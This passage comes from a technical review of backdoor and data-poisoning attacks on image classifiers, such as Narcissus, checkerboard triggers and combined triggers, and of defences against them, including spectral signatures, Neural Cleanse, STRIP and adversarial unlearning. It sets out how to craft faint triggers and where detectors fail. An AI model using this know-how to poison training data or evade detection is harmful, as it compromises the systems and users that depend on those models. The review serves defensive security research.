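$$\delta_i\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\Big(\delta_i-\alpha\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\delta_i}\big[1-\cos(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}},\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}})\big],\,-\epsilon,\,\epsilon\Big).$$

The two losses are the same as in Souri and colleagues' attack, with the universal perturbation in place of the patch. After this stage, the training images no longer contain the exact pattern that the attacker adds at test time. Average success on MNIST rose to 97.03%.

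The gain was smaller on CIFAR-10, with 500 images poisoned at 16/255. The success rate rose from 82.43% to 90.65% on ResNet-18 and from 96.30% to 98.51% on VGG11. The attacker has the victim's training data but doesn't need to know the victim model's architecture, although a poor surrogate can greatly weaken the attack. Poison computed on MobileNetV2 succeeded only 32.44% of the time against ResNet-18.

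These networks had a clean accuracy of only 82% to 86%, while those of Zeng and colleagues reached about 95%. If a trigger works best where ordinary features are hard to learn, this attack might be less effective on a better-trained network.

### How much of the success comes from poisoning

The attackers designed all these triggers to favour the target label even on a model without a backdoor, so the triggers' success rate on a clean model is an important baseline. Zhao and colleagues do not give this rate. They report more than 40% success with less than 1% of the data poisoned. If that percentage is a share of the target class, which had 101 training videos, they poisoned one video at most, and a patch that needs so little poisoning might work nearly as well with none. Lederer and colleagues plot their trigger's success without poisoning but give no figures for it in their text.

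Zeng and colleagues list a success rate of 0.44% for a clean CIFAR-10 network without specifying the trigger. Ordinary mistakes would produce about the same figure. The network misclassified 4.41% of clean images, and if those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, about 0.49% of images from other classes would be labeled "bird". The 0.44% therefore looks like the rate for unaltered images, or for a trigger with no effect, and is weak evidence of how a clean network responds to a *Narcissus* trigger at 48/255.

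Much of that attack's success depends on tripling the trigger's magnitude to 48/255 at test time. When Lederer and colleagues limited the trigger to 16/255, the attack succeeded 59.06% of the time on ResNet-18 with 500 poisoned images. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, also poisoned 500 images and measured 50% success with the same limit but 92% with the original settings. Twenty times as much poison therefore did not make up for a weaker trigger. The stronger trigger might activate the backdoor more reliably, or it might just be a stronger adversarial perturbation. Only a test on a clean model at 48/255 could distinguish these explanations.

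### A bound on the backdoor's error

Yu and colleagues asked when a clean-label trigger must work. Their first theorem shows that, with 10% of the target class poisoned, the test error on ordinary images is at most about 4.2 times the error on the poisoned training set, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows.

The second theorem covers triggered images. Let $F$ be the victim's network, $G$ a network trained on clean data, and $\alpha$ the poisoned share of the target class. The bound depends on three properties of the trigger:

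- $q$ is the average probability that $G$ still gives the correct class when target-class images carry the trigger.
- $\tau$ measures how differently $F-G$, the part of the response that poisoning added, scores the target class for the trigger alone and for the trigger on a picture.
- $\lambda$ compares the triggers on other classes' images with those on target-class images, and equals 1 when all images share one trigger.

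Leaving out the terms that usually shrink with more data, the share of triggered images that escape the target label is at most

$$\lambda\cdot O\Big(\frac{L}{\alpha}+q+\tau+\frac{\lambda-1}{\lambda}\Big),$$

where $L$ is the victim's average loss on the poisoned training set.

The proof starts from the fact that a victim with a low training loss assigns triggered target-class training images to the target class. If $q$ is small, the clean network would not do this, so the label must come from $F-G$. If $\tau$ is small, $F-G$ responds to the trigger regardless of the image's content. If $\lambda$ is close to 1, test images from other classes carry a similar trigger, so the victim assigns them to the target class too.

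No single familiar perturbation meets all three conditions well at a small budget. An adversarial perturbation makes $q$ small but varies between images. The error-minimising noise from unlearnable examples is easy to learn and similar across images, but it leaves the clean network's predictions mostly intact. Yu and colleagues combined the two, putting error-minimising noise in the top left corner of each image and a PGD perturbation away from the image's correct class in the rest. The trigger therefore varies between images, although its corner looks much the same in all of them. The attacker needs clean training data to train two surrogates. The PGD part uses an ordinary classifier, and the corner uses a two-class network that separates perturbed images from clean ones.

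The table compares this trigger with simpler ones on CIFAR-10, using 500 poisoned images and a ResNet-18 victim model. Yu and colleagues include test images that already belong to the target class, so a trigger with no effect would score about 10%.

| Trigger | Success at 16/255 (%) | Success at 32/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One random pattern for all images | 12 | 99 |
| Universal adversarial perturbation | 51 | 92 |
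| Adversarial perturbation for each image | 22 | 80 |
| Error-minimising noise | 30 | 93 |
| Combined trigger | 93 | 99 |

At the smaller budget, the combination did far better than either of its parts. At the larger budget, a fixed random pattern, which requires no gradients, did as well as the combination and better than the universal perturbation.

The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. *Narcissus* works even though it makes target-class images easier for a clean network to classify, which pushes $q$ towards 1 and makes the bound uninformative. The bound also contains unspecified constants, so one cannot calculate a success rate from it. The theorem was useful mainly because it suggested the combined trigger.

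### A pattern derived without gradients

The checkerboard trigger of Yang and colleagues comes from a calculation about images rather than models. Adding a pattern $\delta$ with strength $s$ to every image moves the average image but leaves the spread of the images unchanged. Fisher's ratio measures how far apart two groups are along a given direction, as the squared distance between their averages divided by the sum of their variances. For the best direction, it equals

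$$\frac{s^2}{2}\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of clean images. The value is large when $\delta$ points where natural images hardly vary. Tanay and Griffin blamed the same kind of direction for tilted decision boundaries.

An attacker without the training data does not know $\Sigma$. Yang and colleagues therefore relied on the fact that neighbouring pixels in natural images tend to be similar. They also required the pattern to be the same in all three colour channels, so that it changes only brightness. With $g_i$ between −1 and 1 for each pixel, the problem becomes to maximise

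$$a\sum_{(i,j)}(g_i-g_j)^2+b\sum_i g_i^2,$$

where the first sum runs over pairs of pixels that touch horizontally or vertically, and $a$ and $b$ are positive. No pair can contribute more than $4a$, and it does so only when one pixel is +1 and the other −1. A checkerboard achieves this for every pair at once. In a 2 × 2 image with $a=1$, its four pairs contribute 16, while stripes contribute 8. The checkerboard and its reverse are the only solutions, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$.

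The attacker then adds the pattern to randomly chosen target-class images. This requires no surrogate and no update rule. Preparing the poison took less than a tenth of a second, compared with roughly 1,000 to 100,000 seconds for most of the optimised attacks. The trigger has little effect on a clean model, so nearly all of its success comes from poisoning.

A network may fail to learn a pattern even if it is easy to separate statistically. Yang and colleagues tested this with eight patterns on CIFAR-10, all with 20 poisoned images at 10/255.

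| Pattern | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.64 |
| Random values of +1 and −1 | 4.15 |
| Optimised on the measured covariance, all colours free | 10.23 |
| Optimised on the measured covariance, brightness only | 93.48 |
| Horizontal stripes | 58.44 |
| Vertical stripes | 84.01 |
| Checkerboard of 2 × 2 blocks | 33.93 |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 95.72 |

The third row fits the theory poorly. The researchers optimised that pattern for the original objective, using the real covariance of the training images and fewer restrictions, but it mostly failed. Horizontal and vertical stripes also score the same on the simplified objective for a square image but differ by 26 points in practice. The restriction to brightness, which Yang and colleagues justified separately, seems to matter as much as the separability argument.

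With a single poisoned CIFAR-10 image, the attack still succeeded 74.41% of the time. It was harder on 100 ImageNet classes, where it needed 520 poisoned images (40% of the target class) and a perturbation size of 16/255 to reach a success rate of 83.76%. Against a small vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, it succeeded only 35.77% of the time with 20 poisoned images and 53.58% with 100.

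### What gradients still add

The evidence that gradients help is now weak for a faint pattern over a whole photograph. In the 20-image test at 10/255, Yang and colleagues measured 10.18% for the combined trigger of Yu and colleagues and 0.53% for *Narcissus*. On the ImageNet classes, the closest competitor with a limited budget was COMBAT, which trains a generator to produce its triggers and reached 57.68%.

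The *Narcissus* figure is hard to accept. Zeng and colleagues reported 30.6% success with 25 images and a budget of only 2/255. Even if they tripled that trigger at test time, it would have been 6/255, weaker than the 10/255 that Yang and colleagues used. When Yang and colleagues raised the test-time trigger to 15/255, success rose only to 0.97%. The two groups used different target classes and surrogates, but a gap this large suggests that the baseline did not work as designed.

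A second comparison, with 500 poisoned images, has a related problem. Yang and colleagues list 50.1% for *Narcissus* under its published settings, but Yu and colleagues measured 92% with the settings Zeng and colleagues had chosen. The lower figure matches the 50% that Yu and colleagues measured with the test-time trigger limited to 16/255. Yang and colleagues also list 93.1% for the combined trigger, 100% for the checkerboard and 92.5% for SIG, a fixed wave pattern that also uses no gradients. With that much poison, several different kinds of trigger work, and computing one has no obvious benefit.

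Gradients matter much more when the trigger has to fit into a small patch. In the video experiments, when the training videos had no extra perturbation, the computed patch succeeded 61.1% of the time, compared with 2.2% for a random patch and 0% for a fixed one. Lederer and colleagues compared a computed 8 × 8 patch with an arbitrary one on CIFAR-10, using gradient alignment for both. The computed patch's success rate was 46 percentage points higher on average across three architectures. Some of this gain may come from weaknesses that unpoisoned models also have, though the patch would still serve an attacker who only wants the wrong label.

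The checkerboard also depends on a grid of pixels and on the smoothness of natural images. It would have to be derived again for sensor readings, or for pictures with different statistics. Optimising a trigger requires only a surrogate model and a rule for which changes are acceptable. Zeng and colleagues, for example, made their trigger smooth by applying a low-pass filter after every update.

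## Finding and removing perturbation-based backdoors

The choice of defence depends on what the defender can access. Someone who trains a network can examine the training images, and someone who downloads one can examine its weights, but a customer of an online service can only send inputs and read the predictions. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) compared more than twenty detection methods by the access they need and found only two earlier ones that could check a single model before deployment with a few clean images and no access to its weights. Faint computed triggers add another difficulty because researchers have tested most defences on visible patches, as Abad and colleagues found in their review.

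### Outliers among the training images

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, start by training a network on the suspect data. For every label, they take the features $R(x_i)$ that a late layer computes for each image with that label, subtract the average $\bar R$, and find the direction $v$ in which the results vary most. In matrix terms, $v$ is the top right singular vector of the centred features. They give each image the score

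$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2 ,$$

remove the highest-scoring images of every class, and train a new network. They remove 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images that the defender expects, so the method needs a guess at the poisoning rate and discards some clean images.

The method works because a network amplifies whatever predicts the label. The poisoned images stood out in the later layers, though not as raw pixels. When Tran and colleagues added backdoored planes to the CIFAR-10 birds, the largest singular value rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. In their ResNet tests with 500 mislabelled images in a class of 5,000, one round of removal left at most seven of the mislabelled images. After retraining, the trigger's success rate was usually within about a percentage point of its rate on a clean network.

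Tran and colleagues also prove when the score must separate the two groups. If poisoned images make up a share $\rho$ of the class, and the variance of either group is at most $\sigma^2$ in any direction, it is enough that

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poisoned}}\|_2^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\rho},$$

where the two $\mu$ are the groups' average features. With 10% of the class poisoned, the averages must lie about $7.7\sigma$ apart. With 20 images in 5,000, which was enough for the checkerboard trigger, they must lie about $39\sigma$ apart. The guarantee is therefore weakest against attacks that need very little poison.

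A computed trigger may also make poisoned images harder to distinguish from clean ones. *Narcissus* pushes target-class images further towards their own class, so they are less likely to look like outliers than planes mislabelled as birds. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, describe AdvDoor's universal perturbation as a way to evade spectral detection. In their CIFAR-10 tests, SPECTRE, a later filter, found 488 of 500 BadNets images but performed much worse when there were 5,000 poisoned images.

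Abad and colleagues tested spectral signatures on CIFAR-100 against BadNets, AdvDoor, *Narcissus* and two other attacks. The attacks' average success rate after filtering was 41.4% with 0.5% of the training set poisoned and 95.3% with 20%. Much of this increase probably comes from CIFAR-100's small classes. Each has 500 training images, so mislabelling 5% of the whole training set puts about 2,500 poisoned images into a class with fewer than 500 clean ones. The theorem behind spectral signatures assumes that poisoned images are a minority, so the result at 0.5%, where they make up about a third of the target class in a dirty-label attack, is a fairer test.

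*SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for federated learning, still uses this score but without the square, and flags only images that score far above the average. Since $v$ and $-v$ are equally valid singular vectors, this version needs a rule for choosing the sign, or it may flag images at the wrong end of the score distribution.

### Searching a trained network for a trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, needs the network's weights and some clean images but not the training data. It assumes that an unusually small change can move any image into the attacker's target class. For each class $t$, the defender uses gradient descent to find a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ that send clean images there:

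$$\min_{m,p}\ \sum_i J\big((1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot p,\ t\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1 .$$

The first term lowers the loss for class $t$, and the second keeps the mask small. The defender then compares the mask sizes of all the classes. Suppose they are 55, 57, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 68, 70 and 12. The median is 61, and the median distance from it is 4.5. Neural Cleanse divides each class's distance from the median by 1.4826 times 4.5, which gives 7.3 for the class with the mask of size 12. It flags classes with small masks and a value above 2, so it would flag that class.

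With a fixed mask and no penalty, the Neural Cleanse objective becomes the one Zhao and colleagues used to compute their video trigger. The search for a faint universal perturbation is almost the same, but it limits how much any value changes instead of how much of the picture changes. Unpoisoned networks also have universal perturbations, so Neural Cleanse will usually find some pattern for every class. If one class is much easier to reach than the rest, perhaps because it has a distinctive texture, Neural Cleanse can flag it even when there is no backdoor.

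The area penalty can also make a faint trigger hard to detect. A 3 × 3 patch needs a mask of size 9. Changing all 1,024 pixels of a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image by 10 levels, with black and white as the pattern, requires a mask value of about 0.08 at every pixel, or 80 in total. In the example above, a mask of that size would look like those of the clean classes. The search may find a smaller part of the pattern that also works, but this is not guaranteed.

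The evidence on whole-image triggers is mixed. In CIFAR-10 tests by Niu and colleagues, repair with Neural Cleanse cut the attack success rate from 98.96% to 1.79% for SIG, which adds a wave pattern, and from 100% to 0.63% for Blended, which mixes a fixed picture into the image. At a common mixing strength of 20%, Blended can change a pixel's value by up to 51 levels, so this result may not carry over to fainter patterns. Neural Cleanse failed against WaNet, which warps the image, and against an input-aware attack that generates a new trigger for each image, because neither has a single pattern to recover.

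Abad and colleagues also tested Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors, Unicorn and BAN, on ten poisoned models per setting. The detectors found successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors but missed successful *Narcissus* ones. AdvDoor's trigger resembles a universal attack, which could explain why the detectors found it, but not why they missed the *Narcissus* trigger, which is also universal.

Popovic and colleagues search for triggers without using gradients. Their defender picks a type of trigger, such as a patch or a blended pattern, then randomly changes a candidate and keeps changes that improve its smoothed success rate. Early on, the search sometimes accepts a worse candidate, which helps it escape local optima. This method, simulated annealing, detected backdoors almost perfectly in their tests. They count any trigger with a high success rate as a vulnerability, whether deliberate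 or accidental. This definition makes sense for someone deciding whether to use a model, but finding such a trigger does not show that anyone poisoned the data. Retraining on cleaned data may reproduce an accidental vulnerability.

### Blending inputs at test time

STRIP, which Yansong Gao and colleagues introduced in 2019, checks each input as it arrives. The defender blends the input $x$ with $N$ clean pictures $x_j$ and measures how uncertain the predictions are:

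$$H(x)=-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_k p_k(x\oplus x_j)\,\log p_k(x\oplus x_j),$$

where $\oplus$ stands for blending and $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. An ordinary dog blended with a ship, a frog and a truck should produce varied and hesitant predictions. If the dog carries a BadNets patch, the patch remains visible in every blend and the network keeps predicting the target class. With ten classes and 99% confidence in one of them every time, $H$ is about 0.08, while evenly spread probabilities give 2.30. The defender rejects inputs with an unusually low value.

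This test assumes that the trigger survives blending and outweighs what the other picture adds. Mixing two pictures equally shrinks a perturbation of 8 levels to 4, while the second picture may change each pixel by dozens. A perturbation computed for one image also depends on that image's gradients, which blending changes. Both effects are consistent with STRIP's failure to separate PPT's triggered images from clean ones. A fixed pattern at 48 levels, the strength *Narcissus* uses at test time, would keep 24 after equal mixing and should be easier to catch.

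Scale-Up, a newer input filter, multiplies an image's pixel values and checks whether the prediction stays the same. In the CIFAR-100 tests by Abad and colleagues, attacks still succeeded on 48.6% of triggered inputs on average when 0.5% of the data was poisoned, and on 84.3% when 20% was.

### Fine-tuning, pruning and adversarial unlearning

The simplest way to repair a suspect network is fine-tuning, which continues training on a small set of clean images in the hope that the network stops responding to the trigger. Clean images never contain the trigger, so training on them does little directly to weaken the weights that respond to it. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean images before fine-tuning, makes sense if the backdoor uses separate neurons. But a perturbation built from the target class's ordinary features may use neurons that the network also needs to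 classify clean images.

I-BAU, short for implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning, trains the network against a worst-case trigger:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_\theta(x_i+\delta,\,y_i).$$

Unlike in ordinary adversarial training, the inner search finds a single perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss on all $n$ clean images. The outer step changes the weights $\theta$ so that the network still gives the correct labels. If the attacker's trigger is a fixed added pattern within the limit $C$, the inner search could find it. The loss on the triggered images then cannot exceed the true maximum, so lowering that maximum disables the trigger without the need to identify it. In practice, the inner search may miss the maximum. I-BAU uses implicit differentiation to estimate how the worst perturbation changes with the weights.

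*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023), or SAU, narrows the set of perturbations that the repair has to remove. Suppose that a triggered image still fools the repaired network into giving the target label. The original backdoored network gives it the same wrong label, so the image is an adversarial example that the two networks share:

$$f_\theta(\tilde x)=f_{\theta_0}(\tilde x)\neq y,$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original weights. SAU searches for such shared examples, then trains the repaired network to classify them correctly or at least differently from the original.

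A different wrong label is enough to end the sharing, and the results suggest that this often happens. In one test, SAU reduced the success rate of BadNets from 99.98% to zero, while clean accuracy fell from 45.4% to 39.95%. But the repaired network classified only 6.27% of the triggered images correctly, so the attacker could no longer choose the label but could still cause an error. I-BAU left BadNets at 99.9% success in the same test. Neural Cleanse reduced the average success rate over six attacks to 0.54%, but it also reduced average clean accuracy from 45.33% to 20.1%.

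Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, compute a separate untargeted adversarial perturbation for each image on the backdoored network. They fine-tune the network on the perturbed images with their correct labels, then on the clean originals to recover accuracy. If no clean set is available, they start with a random sample of the poisoned training data. They then keep the images on which the backdoored and repaired networks agree most and repeat the process with this cleaner sample.

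Niu and colleagues compared these repairs on BadNets, Blended, SIG, WaNet and the input-aware attack. The defender had a set of clean images about 5% the size of the training set. The table shows their results averaged over the five attacks.

| Repair | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | Attack success, CIFAR-10 (%) | Clean accuracy, ten ImageNet classes (%) | Attack success, ten ImageNet classes (%) |
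|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6 | 99.5 | 96.7 | 94.3 |
| Fine-pruning | 89.6 | 84.1 | 90.3 | 90.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 89.6 | 8.7 | 95.4 | 34.9 |
| I-BAU | 89.0 | 7.9 | 90.8 | 24.8 |
| Neural attention distillation | 91.3 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 15.9 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 93.8 | 1.0 | 94.1 | 0.9 |

On CIFAR-10, plain fine-tuning removes most of the backdoor effect, so adversarial examples add little. They matter more on the ImageNet classes, where fine-tuning left BadNets with a 95.84% attack success rate and adversarial fine-tuning reduced it to 1.69%. The researchers who ran this comparison also developed the method that performed best. None of the five attacks uses an adversarial perturbation computed on a surrogate, so the table does not show how well these repairs work against PPT or *Narcissus*.

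### Removal on harder datasets

Abad and colleagues included both AdvDoor and *Narcissus* in their 2025 tests. They ran each defence with its published default settings, which may understate how well some defences can work but matches the situation of a defender who doesn't know the attack. This table gives CIFAR-100 results averaged over attacks and architectures. In the last two columns, 1% of the training set was poisoned.

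| Defence | Clean accuracy, no poison (%) | Clean accuracy, 1% poison (%) | Attack success, 1% poison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 69.1 | 57.9 | 63.5 |
| Neural attention distillation | 68.3 | 64.5 | 33.2 |
| PDB | 71.6 | 64.8 | 36.7 |
| I-BAU | 39.6 | 40.2 | 24.6 |
| Metasift | 12.6 | 12.3 | 22.7 |

PDB plants a second, defensive backdoor to override the attacker's, and Metasift is designed to pick out a clean part of the training data. I-BAU's accuracy was about as low when there was no backdoor, so the repair itself causes most of the loss. Two other defences kept about 80% accuracy on unpoisoned data.

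The results behind these averages vary widely by trigger. Distillation and PDB reduced the success rate of several simpler attacks to 1% or less, with clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. Against *Narcissus*, the methods with the lowest attack success reduced clean accuracy to single digits. The most usable compromise was Trap and Replace, which confines the backdoor to part of the network and then replaces that part. It left attack success at about 22% and clean accuracy at 53%.

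On the full ImageNet, the ranking of defences changed completely. Metasift kept about 71% accuracy with at most 0.7% attack success against BadNets, Blended and WaNet, while I-BAU and distillation severely reduced clean accuracy. These results don't cover *Narcissus*, which Abad and colleagues could not test at comparable poisoning rates because each ImageNet class is such a small part of the dataset. In ten trials with BadNets on CIFAR-100, the attack success rate after repair fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences, so small differences between single runs mean little.

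### Whether ordinary attacks expose the backdoor

Mu and colleagues based their repair on the observation that a backdoored network often assigns images from an untargeted attack to the backdoor's target class. With a WaNet backdoor on CIFAR-10, more than 40% of the adversarial images received the target label, whereas those computed on a clean network were spread about evenly over the wrong classes. The adversarial images also had features similar to those of triggered images. For WaNet, the average distance between the two sets of features was 15.85, compared with 48.13 when the adversarial images came from a clean network. Fine-tuning on correctly labeled adversarial images should therefore work somewhat like fine-tuning on correctly labeled triggered images.

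For a linear classifier with an added trigger, Mu and colleagues prove a minimum for the share of the perturbation's length that lies along the trigger. The minimum rises with the number of poisoned images and the size of the trigger, but it never exceeds

$$\frac{\sqrt2-1}{\sqrt{(\sqrt2-1)^2+1}}\approx 0.38 .$$

A random direction in 3,072 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.018 with the trigger, so the alignment is real. But the perturbation could still point about 67° away from the trigger, which is too far to support the paper's description of the two as "very similar".

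Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, saw the opposite. Their untargeted PGD attack fooled the backdoored networks, but the target class was among the least common wrong answers. The two WaNet experiments on CIFAR-10 differ in several ways:

| | Mu and colleagues | Abad, Franch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Pre-activation ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet |
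| Clean accuracy | 94.15% | 78.90% |
| Success of the original trigger | 99.50% | 60.29% |
| Untargeted attack | Settings chosen for each backdoor | 20 PGD steps at 8/255 |
| Adversarial images in the target class | More than 40% | 1.03% |

If the backdoor has made the target class the easiest wrong label to reach, an untargeted attack will move many images into that class. In a less accurate network with a weaker backdoor, other classes may be closer. This could explain the disagreement, though neither group tested it by varying the backdoor's strength. The settings were also chosen separately for each backdoor, which a defender who doesn't know which backdoor is present could not do. Niu and colleagues later saw the original pattern with Euclidean and maximum-norm budgets and with two kinds of attack, but several of them had also worked on the 2022 paper.

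A concentration of adversarial examples in one class is a reason to suspect a backdoor, but an even spread doesn't rule one out. Training on perturbed images with correct labels may still repair the model without this concentration, since it can weaken the network's response to a trigger in other ways.

### New triggers after a repair

Abad, Franch and colleagues then asked whether a network is safe once its known trigger stops working. They averaged a late layer's features over clean images and over the same images with the trigger, and took the difference, scaled to length one, as the backdoor direction $d$. Their feature-guided attack uses signed steps to maximise

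$$-J(x',t)+\beta\,\langle\varphi(x'),d\rangle ,$$

where $\varphi$ gives the layer's features and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. With $\beta=0$, this is ordinary targeted PGD. The extra term favours perturbations that move the features in the same direction as the original trigger.

The attack was applied to CIFAR-10 networks that had been repaired with either distillation or BAN, which fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons. A success rate near 10% means a trigger has no effect.

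| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN (%) | New triggers after BAN (%) | Original trigger after distillation (%) | New triggers after distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73 | 80.88 | 8.92 | 63.38 |
| Blended | 9.44 | 87.48 | 7.86 | 79.11 |
| WaNet | 8.58 | 81.96 | 10.37 | 68.06 |
| Input-aware | 21.13 | 74.22 | 10.43 | 85.02 |

The researchers concluded that the repairs had removed the trigger but left the backdoor. The table supports only the narrower claim that other perturbations can still produce the same label after one trigger is disabled. It does not show that those perturbations use what remains of the backdoor, because any undefended network is vulnerable to targeted attacks. In Nakkiran's experiment, ordinary PGD at 8/255 made an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 network assign 99.6% of images to a chosen class. At the same limit, targeted PGD succeeded on 97% to 99% of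 images on the networks with BadNets, Blended and WaNet backdoors, and on only 22.34% with the input-aware one, so the backdoor did not make the target class noticeably easier to reach.

The clean networks in the study provide a baseline for the original triggers, but not for the new ones. The extra term in the attack does not replace that baseline, because the trigger moves images into the target class, so $d$ may also contain features that the network uses to recognise ordinary members of that class. The paper's later definition of the "backdoor region" includes every feature vector that the network assigns to the target label, so any successful targeted attack would enter it. A better test would run the same attack on a clean network, and also aim it at other classes on the repaired one. If the old target class remained easier to reach than the others, that would be evidence of a surviving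 backdoor.

Training on the new triggers with correct labels did not solve the problem either. After five epochs of such training on the BadNets model, the triggers used in training still succeeded 97.70% of the time, and newly computed ones 97.24%. This is consistent with the success of adversarial fine-tuning, which Mu and colleagues measured on the original trigger. A repair can make a network ignore a corner patch but leave it vulnerable to perturbations computed for each image.

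### Adversarial training on poisoned data

Tran and colleagues pointed out that a network robust to all changes within some budget must also resist any trigger within that budget. Adversarial training on poisoned data is not guaranteed to produce such a network, because the poisoned labels can conflict with the clean ones. Suppose a trigger changes each pixel by at most 8 levels and adversarial training uses the same budget. Training on a clean picture of a cat teaches the network to label every version within 8 levels as "cat", including the one with the trigger. Training on a poisoned copy labelled "dog" teaches it to label every version within 8 levels of that copy as "dog", including the clean picture. If few images are poisoned, the network should usually learn the clean label.

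A bright patch avoids this conflict. If it changes pixels by 200 levels, an 8-level attack during training leaves it almost intact. Adversarial training also makes the faint features of ordinary images less reliable, so the network is more likely to rely on the patch. This is consistent with *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020), which found that networks became more vulnerable to backdoors as their robustness to adversarial examples increased.

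Yinghua Gao and colleagues replied in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) that the outcome depends on how the training images are changed. Training on spatially transformed images, rather than images with small pixel changes, gave notable protection against common patch triggers, and a combination of methods protected against a wider range of triggers. Niu and colleagues still write that adversarial training cannot defend against backdoors when the training data is poisoned, but these results show that claim is too general.

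For perturbation-based triggers, the budget at test time matters most. Adversarial training at 8/255 may prevent a network from learning a faint pattern, just as it restored much of the accuracy lost to error-maximising poisons. But it doesn't guarantee protection if the attacker triples the pattern's strength after training, as *Narcissus* does. Adversarial fine-tuning on trusted images avoids the conflict between labels, because those images include no poisoned examples from which the network could relearn the trigger.
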